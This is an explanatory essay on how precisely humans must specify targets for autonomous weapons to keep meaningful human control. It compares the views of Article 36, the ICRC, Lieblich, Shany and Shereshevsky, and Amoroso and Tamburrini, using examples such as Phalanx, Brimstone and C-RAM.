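# How precisely must a human specify the target? Targeting instructions and meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

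## From a human order to a strike: what an instruction fixes and what it leaves open

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets (applies force to them) without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defines it almost identically, as a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Autonomy in other functions does not count, so the definition excludes a missile that steers itself to a target its crew has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, which recommend or rank targets for humans but apply no force themselves.

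An autonomous weapon fires when sensor measurements of heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions match a stored description of a target. This does not require artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

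Some of these weapons are decades old. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, names Phalanx as the best-known example. The US Navy introduced this radar-guided gun in 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once switched on, it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input. Militaries have mostly used such systems against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human watching who can stop them, but that is changing. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target) that reportedly uses AI to find and attack targets with no operator involved. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but Sari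 would exclude them because a mine makes no comparison and only reacts to whatever steps on it.

A human still gives each of these weapons its orders. A targeting instruction is everything a human specifies before a strike about what the weapon may attack. It includes spoken and written orders, the settings loaded into the weapon, and its operating limits, which restrict where and when it may strike and how many times.

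### Meaningful human control

Most governments and campaigners agree that humans must keep some control over autonomous weapons. The standard is usually called "meaningful human control". It requires humans to have enough control over the use of force that it is really their own act and they can answer for it. There is no agreement on how much control is enough.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 that criticised UK government policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports its findings to a supervisor. The note said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system assessed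 the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a promise of human control excludes very little, since a human sets some parameters for every weapon. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. This would require the people responsible to have adequate information about the target area, the objects proposed for attack and the likely effects. A human would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people responsible would be accountable for the outcome. The group accepted that one attack could include several target objects, but argued that control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried out several attacks that each required new consideration of the target and context.

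UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people were already using "meaningful human control" without the qualifier "over individual attacks", so the phrase might equally mean control over weapon systems or over certain functions within them. The difference matters for targeting instructions. Thorough testing and training might be enough for control over a weapon system, but control over an individual attack comes closer to requiring control over the specific target.

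There is more agreement on what falls short. Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing written in 2016 with Richard Moyes of Article 36, started from two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not really control anything. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, used a similar picture of someone in a closed room who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. They then looked at how soldiers, pilots and naval crews already use weapons, and concluded that meaningful human control has three essential components:

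1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that existing practice could meet. They rejected a rival proposal that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area because, they argued, people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult. None of their own three components requires a human to pick the particular target. An operator who knows only the kind of target, the area and how the weapon usually behaves might satisfy all three, depending on how much information is enough.

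### Aiming at a place and aiming at a description

Weapons differ in what a human must supply before they can work. In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, Moyes divided them into two broad groups. Weapons in one group apply force to a "where and when". A commander judges that the intended target is at a certain place at a certain time, and the shell or bomb goes there. The target can be anything someone can locate, and the weapon needs no model of what it looks like.

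Other weapons apply force to a "what". The commander limits the area and period in which the weapon can apply force, and its sensors and processor determine exactly when and where it does so within those limits. Naval mines, missile-defence guns and some guided missiles all work this way. Because no human assesses the sensor readings before the weapon fires, the weapon must carry some encoded description of its target.

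That encoded version is the target profile, the pattern of sensor data that triggers the weapon to apply force. It can be very crude. The profile of a typical anti-personnel mine is a weight of more than about 10 kilograms pressing on a spring, and an anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kilograms. Some torpedoes use an acoustic signature, some anti-armour munitions use a vehicle's heat and shape, and some counter-missile systems use a radar signature. A profile only approximates the intended target set, which is what the human wants struck, so the mine's spring will respond to a soldier, a child or a goat.

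Someone therefore has to turn the human idea of an enemy tank into measurable features before an order such as "destroy enemy tanks" can have any effect. The commander who later activates the weapon may have had no part in that work. Moyes accepts that a commander need not know the exact sensor values, but the commander must know which things, wanted and unwanted, will set the weapon off.

### A ladder of specificity

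Specificity is how far an instruction narrows what the weapon may strike. The weapon's interpretive latitude is whatever the instruction leaves open: which object to strike, whether that object fits the instruction, and which to strike first if there are several. The table lists invented orders from most to least specific.

| What the human fixes | Example of an order | Which object? | Does it fit? | Which comes first? |
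|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinate and a time | "Hit this grid reference at 06:00" | Human | Human | Human |
| One designated object | "Attack that launcher" | Human | Human, though the machine may have to find the object again | Does not arise |
| A specific group a human has picked out | "Attack the tanks in that column" | Machine, within the group | Machine, by checking membership of the group | Machine |
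| A class of object within an area | "Attack any launcher you find in this valley before noon" | Machine | Machine | Machine, perhaps just by striking the first match |
| Several classes with a ranking | "Launchers first, then radars, then supply trucks" | Machine | Machine | Human sets the rule, machine applies it |
| A goal or intent | "Keep the bridge safe from missiles tonight" | Machine | Machine, which also works out the description | Machine |

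The most specific orders are those for a bomb guided to fixed coordinates, such as the American JDAM. The bomb cannot select a target, and it will hit the coordinates even if the truck someone saw there has driven off, so an extremely specific order can still be mistaken.

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. When a crew fires one at a single air-defence radar they have already identified, that radar is the designated object. The missile uses the radar's signal to improve its aim, which Sari does not count as target selection because the missile is not choosing between alternatives. But some munitions lock on only after launch, so the crew relies on the seeker to pick up the intended object and not something similar nearby.

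A human who specifies a group as the target has still selected particular, existing objects. The US Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its policy gives as examples of such groups a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. The weapon may select which tank in the formation to hit and in what order, but it may not search for other tanks.

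An order for a class of object removes that restriction. Sari treats this as the central case of autonomous target selection, in which the operator chooses a category and the system searches an area, compares what it detects with the target profile, and takes a match as permission to strike. Israel's Harpy, which hunts for radars, is the standard example. Specificity depends at least as much on the instruction as on the weapon, because the same hardware can carry out both specific and class orders. For example, a crew could fire a homing missile at one known radar, or give it a class order by widening its release settings so that its seeker may accept any radar of a given type within a search area.

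Adding more target classes and ranking them widens what the weapon may hit, but it also gives the human a little more control over which target it strikes. A weapon with a single class and no ranking may strike the first match it meets, which leaves the choice of target to chance. A ranking replaces chance with a human preference, although the weapon still has to apply the ranking and choose between two launchers if it finds two. The weapon's latitude therefore does not grow evenly on all three matters as one goes down the ladder.

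In the least specific kind of instruction, the human gives only a goal and the machine also decides what counts as a target. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) splits targeting into defining a class of target, selecting a target and engaging it. It calls Phalanx and naval mines "two-thirds autonomous" because humans wrote their targeting criteria, and its only example of a machine that does all three is Skynet, from the *Terminator* films. In 2026, Sari still considered it unrealistic for a deployed weapon to run the whole process on board, given the computing power, data and network access it would need. A human is more likely to give a goal to planning software connected to many weapons. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where these systems would fit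 among the Pentagon's existing definitions.

### "That launcher" and "any launcher"

The biggest step on the ladder is easy to miss because the two orders sound so alike. Suppose a drone crew is watching a mobile missile launcher parked under trees beside a farm. Before anyone gives the order "attack that launcher", people can ask whether it is a decoy, whether there is a family in the farmhouse, and whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to that family. These questions are about a particular launcher, so they have answers, even if people get them wrong.

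The order "Attack any launcher you find in this valley before noon" doesn't identify a particular object. The valley may contain six launchers or none, and one of the six may be next to a school. The commander can judge only the description and the valley, by considering what else there might look like a launcher to the sensor, who lives nearby, and how much could change by noon. Operating limits therefore matter much more when an order names a class of targets than when it names a specific one. A smaller area and a shorter time leave fewer possible strikes to consider in advance, and a cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if the commander judged poorly.

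The two orders also go wrong in different ways. If a strike on "that launcher" kills the wrong people, someone misjudged the object or its surroundings, or the weapon missed. Under the broader order, the weapon can work as its designers intended and still destroy something nobody wanted destroyed, because it fit the order's description.

### How militaries narrow the field

Orders of either kind normally come at the end of a longer process, which NATO calls the joint targeting cycle. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on talks with more than fifty practitioners to describe the cycle's six phases. In practice, the phases overlap and staff can return to earlier ones. Political guidance comes first and includes broad sets of approved targets. Staff then turn the guidance into a prioritised list and match each target with a suitable means of attack, which need not be a weapon.

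Sari describes the cycle as a series of filters that reduces many candidates to a few. NATO's governing council decides which kinds of target may be considered. Analysts look for things that matter to the enemy's operations and build a file on each one's location, function and importance. Reviewers check whether the candidate is a lawful target and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack; some candidates go on a restricted list or a no-strike list. Commanders rank the remaining candidates against their objectives. Finally, the crew about to fire must obtain positive identification, which means confirming that what is in front of them is the target that passed the earlier checks. When a target appears too suddenly for this process, staff apply the same kinds of criteria more quickly and less formally.

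Ekelhof concludes that humans exercise control throughout this process, and that a debate focused only on the weapon will overlook most of that control. This is a fair correction, but how reassuring it is depends on the order. By the time a crew receives an order to strike one designated object, people have checked that object at nearly every step. When the order covers a class of objects, people may have checked only the class, and the weapon performs the last steps, including the final identification, on objects that no human has examined.

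Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, apply to every such attack:

- **Distinction.** The parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm expected from it is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
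- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians. One of these is target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to check that what they are going to attack is a lawful target.

These rules bind people, not machines, and they do not say how specific a targeting instruction has to be.

### Four views

The first view is that a human must choose each target, and that describing a kind of target is never enough. The second, which the ICRC restated in August 2026, is that a human may describe a class of targets within tight limits. The ICRC would rule out systems that target people and allow only targets that are military objects by nature, such as warships. The third view is that any division of work between human and machine is acceptable if the attack is lawful. The US Department of Defense comes close to this view, since it asks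 only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The fourth is that commanders should state their intent and let the machine work out the target.

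## First view: a human must choose each target

On the strictest of the four views, a human stays in control when ordering an attack on "that launcher" but not on "any launcher in the valley". Many critics of autonomous weapons would agree because they doubt that a machine can reliably tell a launcher from a milk tanker. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this doubt about telling lawful from unlawful targets as the critics' core objection. The doubt is a poor basis for a permanent rule, since better sensors and software might remove it. Two other arguments do not depend on the machine making mistakes, one about who has to apply the law and one about the discretion that an attacker owes to the people who may be killed.

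### The argument from legal judgement

Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out the legal argument in a paper for a Red Cross expert meeting, printed in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). It relies on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on attacks, and runs as follows:

1. Only human beings have duties under the laws of war. A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles does not apply a legal rule. It carries out a process that a commander took into account when judging whether the planned attack was lawful.
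2. The law attaches these duties to individual attacks. The people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the objective, choose the means and, in some circumstances, cancel.
3. Each attack must have a specific military objective, and that objective must offer a military advantage at the time.
4. People must therefore judge the specific objective in the circumstances of that moment, and they need enough control over the weapon to act on their judgement.

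Moyes concludes that a machine may not identify and attack a military objective unless a human has applied legal judgement to an attack on that objective at that time. Moyes calls programming that judgement into the weapon "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law", because the rules require people to decide case by case.

The argument depends largely on the reference to time. Suppose an enemy unit stores shells in a bus garage on Monday and removes them for good by Thursday. The building looks the same on both days, but by Thursday it is a civilian object again. A target description written on Monday cannot establish whether Thursday's attack is lawful, however well the weapon recognises bus garages.

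Moyes nevertheless stops short of requiring a human to choose each target. Like Article 36 in 2013, he allows one attack to cover several objects and asks for a new human judgement only before the next attack. He also denies that existing law straightforwardly places a very narrow limit on autonomous weapons. He thinks it might be reasonable to let a weapon strike a group of fighting vehicles one by one if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows. As the vehicles spread out, the commander understands less about what surrounds each of them, until at some point, which the law does not define, no proper legal assessment is possible.

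Moyes worries that militaries will stretch the idea of "an attack" to fit what their weapons can do. If a month-long operation across a whole province counted as one attack, a commander could approve it because the overall outcome looked acceptable, even though some of its strikes would have been unlawful on their own. He doubts that national weapons reviews would prevent this, because reviewers would apply the same legal tests that adopting such weapons would help to loosen.

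Moyes's position leads to the strict view only if we also assume that every object struck is a separate objective and needs its own judgement. This assumption is plausible for six launchers in six farmyards, where each strike puts a different family at risk, but much less plausible for six tanks driving in a line. Lawyers also dispute whether a commander can make the required judgement in advance, when activating the weapon.

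### The argument from discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, reach a stricter conclusion through administrative law, the law that governs how officials use their power over individuals. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, presented the argument to a UN expert meeting in Geneva. He complained there that supporters of autonomous weapons can answer any worry about errors by imagining better technology, while opponents appeal to dignity and due process without explaining why those ideas apply in war. The argument is meant to supply that explanation:

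1. Modern war resembles government. Older law treated an enemy state's citizens as part of the enemy. Most wars now set advanced militaries against armed groups in failing states, where no accountable government protects civilians and the attacker decides their fate. An attack there is an exercise of state power over individuals.
2. Officials with such power must consider each decision in its own circumstances, including the rights and interests of the people affected. They may not "fetter" their discretion by committing themselves to an answer in advance.
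3. The laws of war contain a similar duty. Protocol I requires "constant care" in military operations, which Lieblich and Benvenisti read as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing.
4. A weapon that runs on pre-programmed algorithms cannot exercise discretion, because it cannot reflect on its own reasoning. Whoever activates it has therefore fixed the answer in advance.

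Lieblich concludes that humans should make final targeting decisions "when human lives are affected". He adds that this holds only as long as machines lack true discretion, so his argument, unlike Moyes's, would no longer apply if engineers built a machine that had it.

The rule against fettering exists because considering someone's particular case shows respect for that person, and because nobody can foresee complicated situations well enough to decide them all beforehand. The rule does allow general policies. In *British Oxygen*, an English case that Lieblich cites, the judges let a ministry keep a fixed policy on grants as long as it would still listen to an applicant with something new to say. A commander who orders a weapon to strike any launcher in a valley also has a policy, but once the weapon is out of contact, nobody can consider new information about a particular launcher.

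Lieblich anticipates the objection that people exercise discretion when they program or launch the weapon, and answers that this is too early. He argues that programming the weapon to freeze in complex situations would not help, because recognising that a situation is complex also takes discretion. He also sees a dilemma in relying on the launching commander: commanders are unlikely to predict what a sophisticated weapon will do, and a weapon they could predict exactly would be too simple to meet the law's standards. This dilemma is weaker than the rest of his argument. A radar-hunting missile is fairly simple, but it does not need to weigh civilian harm if the commander has already established that the only radars within range are on warships far from any civilian vessel.

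Later events have weakened the comparison with government more than any other premise. In 2016 Lieblich thought that militaries would probably use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that increasingly autonomous systems have since been used broadly in the war between Russia and Ukraine, two states with large armies. The argument therefore has to justify protecting enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and Lieblich thinks it can. The usual moral justification for killing soldiers is that they are presumably a threat, so someone has to judge whether a particular soldier is still a threat or is wounded or surrendering. He also cites scholars who want a duty to capture enemy soldiers where possible, but he accepts that this may not yet be law.

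Another difficulty is that armies routinely limit their own soldiers' discretion. Soldiers are meant to act on an order without reopening the question. They must still refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and they can hold fire if a school bus pulls up beside the target. But this is much less discretion than administrative law requires of officials, who must weigh every case afresh.

### What a perfectly obeyed order leaves out

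In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even granting that such a weapon could distinguish soldiers from civilians better than any human, weigh civilian harm correctly and follow its orders exactly. They define human control narrowly, as a human operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, so designing the weapon or deciding to deploy it does not count.

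Supporters of this view start from the fact that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. So even if a man is a lawful target, someone still has to decide whether to shoot him.

Their main illustration is a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer discussed in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but did not, partly because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but he saw a man holding up his trousers as a fellow creature.

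An autonomous weapon given the order "attack enemy soldiers on that trench line" would kill the man. The order would be clear, the identification correct, and the strike lawful. But on Shany and Shereshevsky's account, the attacker would have no possibility of holding back, and better wording cannot create one. A commander who thought of the case beforehand could add an exception for men holding up their trousers, but the weapon would then just be following a longer order. Shany and Shereshevsky make a similar point about software that imitates human restraint, since its acts of mercy would also be programmed.

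Shany and Shereshevsky avoid resting their argument on human kindness, since soldiers also act out of anger, fear and cruelty. Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons have in mind an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no negative emotions, and that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. Shany and Shereshevsky can accept this because they value the ability to choose, even on a whim. They connect that ability to dignity. A soldier who could have held back remains partly the author of what he does, and the person he is targeting can still hope to be spared.

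They also fear that autonomous weapons would increase the scale of killing. Armies now attack only some of the people and things they lawfully could, but autonomous weapons might attack every legitimate target, all the time, with all the force the law allows. Whether this happens depends on how commanders use them. If a commander activated such a weapon rarely or capped the number of strikes, much of the current restraint would survive, although the commander would exercise it before the engagement rather than during it.

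A weapon's ability to refuse orders on legal grounds would not answer the objection, because it was lawful to kill Orwell's soldier. According to *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* (2026), complex autonomous weapons will be able to refuse a command, for example when many civilians are near the target. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, examine whether an AI system should refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

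Shany and Shereshevsky think that if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed humans and greatly reduced suffering, that could outweigh the loss of choice, but that anyone who wants to use the weapons should first have to make a strong case. They are more cautious about the law than Lieblich and Benvenisti, who say autonomous weapons are already unlawful. Shany and Shereshevsky find no explicit requirement of human control in the laws of war. They see more support in human rights law, where the UN Human Rights Committee in 2019 linked the right to life to dignity and raised doubts about weapons without human compassion and judgement. They would prefer states to write new rules.

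Their argument supports requiring a human who can stop each strike, which is not quite the same as requiring one who chooses each target. A drone ordered to hunt down one particular officer over three days has a very specific instruction, but once it is out of contact nobody can relent. Another weapon might pick its own targets while an operator watches, with time to stop it. By Shany and Shereshevsky's definition, the operator has control over this second weapon, even though its instruction is broader.

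They also require only the formal ability to refuse. They argue that a soldier who defers to a decision-support system keeps this ability, just as soldiers under heavy pressure from comrades or superiors remain criminally responsible for what they do. This requirement is fairly weak, since even the button-presser Roff and Moyes described would meet it.

### Levels of control, and a default with exceptions

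It is hard to turn any of these arguments into a rule while people use phrases as loose as "in the loop". *Losing control of our humanity*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, points out that the phrase could cover merely programming a weapon for a mission. Noel Sharkey (2016), who has chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a finer classification in *Staying in the loop*. He drew on research into how people supervise machines and distinguished five levels of control.

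In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the same committee, Amoroso and Tamburrini adjusted the levels slightly and built a rule on them. They want human control to stop a malfunction from killing civilians, make sure that someone is accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. Their rule makes Levels 1 and 2 the default for every weapon. Under it, a lower level of control is acceptable only if states have agreed internationally on an exception, written as an "if-then" rule about the weapon's mission, its surroundings and the way it works.

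| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack | By default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack | When humans already chose the target during planning, or when the weapon attacks people or crewed objects in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
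| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can override it | For purely defensive systems |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets to meet goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so strict that the targeting decisions are entirely traceable to humans |

A weapon's behaviour is harder to predict if it can loiter, learn how to make decisions or operate in a swarm. Amoroso and Tamburrini take this as a strong reason to keep such a weapon at level 1 or 2 rather than make an exception for it.

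Even level 2 does not guarantee that the human makes a real choice, which this view requires. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, warns that people shown a ranked list of targets may tend to accept the top one unless they have enough time and attention to deliberate. Their approval of a target on the screen therefore does not prove that they made a real choice.

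The line between level 1 and level 5 can be fine. Some missiles can be fired together at several tanks and coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each missile in a sense selects its own target, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still put the attack at level 1 if the order was to destroy "that specific line of enemy tanks", because a human had already identified every tank. They judge differently when a British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box", an area marked out by its operator, for something that fits its target profile. The operator may have good reason to think the box contains valid targets, but the missile makes the final selection. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it.

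Brimstone's history gives them some support. An early version could work only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a human could select the target with a laser. This is good evidence that one military found the mode unsuitable for a war fought among civilians, but weaker evidence that the mode would be unsuitable for a tank battle in open country.

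Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast their rule with the Dutch government's approach, under which humans can exercise meaningful control while planning the attack. They object that commanders would then have no way to influence events during the attack, when the state would still owe civilians a duty of care. The danger is greater with loitering weapons, because the conditions that justified launching one may change while it is still searching.

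Amoroso and Tamburrini's own default rule would keep a new kind of weapon under strict control until states agreed otherwise, but states would first have to adopt the rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that the UN talks would produce a treaty soon, because the United States and some other major military powers opposed one.

### Missile defence, late targets, shells and mines

Missile defence is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a human must choose each target. At the 2016 ICRC meeting, a speaker described the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), which protects military bases. The commander decides when to switch it on, watches it and can switch it off. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set the zones where the gun may fire. The rounds destroy themselves if they miss. The speaker said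 nobody had reported harm to civilians in the previous eleven years.

When participants asked whether operators really had time to intervene, the speaker replied that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. That limits the number of mistakes it could make but does not give the operator more time to catch one. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest special displays, perhaps with colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile, but they concede that some attacks may require a defensive response too fast for a human to follow. In those cases the veto at level 4 is largely nominal, and the real control lies in the decision to switch the system on.

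Defenders of the first view can say that little is lost, because an incoming rocket has nobody on board. Lieblich's conclusion covers only decisions that affect human lives, and a rocket carries no one to spare, as Orwell spared the soldier. This holds as long as the weapon has identified the object correctly. Another speaker at the ICRC meeting said that Israel's Iron Dome intercepted almost 90% of its targets but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats, and aircraft usually have a crew.

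The strict view is harder to defend for targets that appear after launch, because it can let them escape. Suppose a drone is already over the valley when a launcher drives out of a barn, fires and hides again within four minutes. Under the default rule, the drone must send its pictures to a human and wait. If the enemy has jammed the link, it must let the launcher go. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard such targets of opportunity as a central reason for keeping a human involved, since nobody could have assessed them during planning. Shany and Shereshevsky point out that the law permits attacks but never requires them, so a commander who lets the launcher escape has broken no rule. But the launcher may fire again and hit people whom an attack could have protected.

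Artillery raises a different problem, because a gunner does not choose each person a shell will kill and cannot call the shell back, yet hardly anyone says that artillery is outside human control. Lieblich replies that the time between the human decision and the impact is negligible, so circumstances are very unlikely to change in between. A shell also exercises no discretion, since it only follows physical laws. This answers the objection about timing, but if a short delay is harmless, it is hard to see what is wrong with an autonomous weapon that a commander activates for thirty seconds over a small, well-observed area. The reply also does not address respect for the individual, because the gunner, like an autonomous weapon, has not considered the particular people who will be hit.

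Artillery is less of a problem for Moyes's argument, which requires a judgement about a specific objective at a specific time. An artillery commander can make that judgement about a trench or a crossroads without knowing the names of the people there.

Landmines, by contrast, may lie in place for years before they explode, and nobody chooses whom they kill. Lieblich accepts the comparison but says mines may themselves be indiscriminate, precisely because they bind discretion in advance. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but anti-vehicle and naval mines remain lawful, so his reply implies that more of existing practice is wrong than most governments would accept. That need not defeat his argument. Roff and Moyes treat as an open question how far current practice should shape expectations, given that human control over some existing weapons is already limited.

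Lieblich also thinks that autonomous weapons would be worse than mines in one respect. A reasonable commander knows that a mine cannot tell a tank from a tractor, and so will limit its use. The same commander may trust an apparently clever weapon to make that judgement and stop making it personally. Lieblich supports this prediction about commanders only with a general tendency to rely on computers, not with evidence from commanders who have used both kinds of weapon.

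## Second view: describing a class of targets is enough, within tight limits

On the second view, a commander does not always need to know which target a weapon will hit. Suppose a commander tells a weapon to attack any enemy warship it finds in an empty stretch of ocean during the next hour. If everything in the area that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, will remain one for the whole hour, and has no civilians nearby, then the commander has already judged every possible strike. Learning which one will happen would not change that judgement.

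This means assessing everything the weapon might encounter instead of a single object, which is usually harder. According to the ICRC, users must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee. In its view, they must finish this assessment by the time they activate the weapon, which is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

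Moyes worries about the bus garage, which stops being a military objective once the shells have gone. Supporters of this view can reply that a warship at sea is very unlikely to become a civilian object within the hour. The view also allows for weapons that may do less damage than the alternatives. Article 36 lists several perceived advantages of weapons triggered by sensors, including that they can hit targets whose exact position is unknown, and may do so more precisely or with less force than other weapons. Without them, an army looking for tanks hidden in a wood might shell the whole wood.

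### What the ICRC would prohibit

In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) describes its approach as "two-tier" because states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC stressed in August 2026 that it wanted to ban only the two categories it considers the most dangerous.

One category is unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. A weapon may be unpredictable because of its design, as with a machine-learning system that keeps changing after activation, or a swarm whose drones together behave in ways nobody programmed. The way someone uses a weapon can also make it unpredictable. For the ICRC, a commander who activates a weapon against enemy vehicles without knowing what else in the area could trigger it is doing something close to firing blind. The user therefore needs to know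 how the sensors work, what the target profile covers, and how darkness, weather or enemy decoys might affect them.

This prohibition follows from the case for the second view, since nobody can judge all the possible strikes without knowing what they are. How much it would ban is less clear. The ICRC says that weapons that use machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, but some do not change after activation. A drone might carry a fixed image-recognition program that engineers have tested on thousands of vehicles. Its user could have good evidence of how often it makes mistakes and still be unable to explain any particular one. The ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about effects, which such a drone might offer, but it also asks that the user be able to explain those effects, which is harder.

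The other category is weapons that target people.

### The case against targeting people by profile

The ICRC's main argument is legal. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and why, and the answer can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, but one who steals them for personal gain is not. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to fire it. The United States and Canada take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that large numbers of such weapons might leave no survivors by repeatedly striking soldiers who are already wounded or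 giving up.

A description can replace a judgement only if everything that fits it remains a lawful target until the strike. "Enemy soldier" fails this test, because any soldier may be wounded or surrender before the weapon arrives. Better sensors might weaken this argument, although they would have to detect intentions as well as movements.

Article 36's moral argument does not depend on what sensors can do. Moyes objects that a weapon aimed at people reduces each of them to a few measurable characteristics and then kills them for having those characteristics. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) similarly said that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Moyes also fears which characteristics the target profiles would include. He cites press reports that the United States counted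 all military-age men killed in drone strike zones as combatants unless later evidence cleared them. A presidential aide called this account a "wild oversimplification". If officials could accept age and sex as proof that a dead man had been a fighter, Moyes sees little to stop them from using the same markers in a weapon's target profile.

Both proposals, however, would let a weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside. Moyes says that arguing against profiles of people is different from arguing against harm to people. That distinction is sensible for the legal argument, since a tank that is moving and firing seldom has a wounded crew. It is harder to reconcile with the moral argument, since the crew also die because a sensor matched a pattern, and nobody has the chance to spare them as Orwell spared the soldier. A defender can answer that the pattern describes a machine built for fighting,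 so no one's body or behaviour is the criterion for killing them. That answer will satisfy people who think the wrong lies in treating a person as data, but not Shany and Shereshevsky, who care about whether someone could have held back.

Many states made a similar distinction when they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle ones. But a profile meant for objects can still match people. Moyes cites Loughborough University research which found that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kilograms, enough to detonate a common anti-vehicle mine.

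### What each limit does

The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons by target type, duration, area, number of strikes and situation, and would require human supervision where feasible. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, sorts such measures into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on its surroundings, and supervision. It concludes that users need all three to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them.

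The settings determine how much a commander has to foresee. Suppose the order is to attack any launcher in a valley before noon. Naming launchers rather than vehicles in general reduces the kinds of object that can trigger a strike. A shorter period leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date. A farmhouse that was empty at nine may have a family in it by eleven. A smaller area is one the commander can find out about. Article 36 points out that the relevant area is the one in which the sensors search for targets, which may be much smaller than the weapon's range. A missile could fly a long way with its seeker switched off and search only the last two kilometres.

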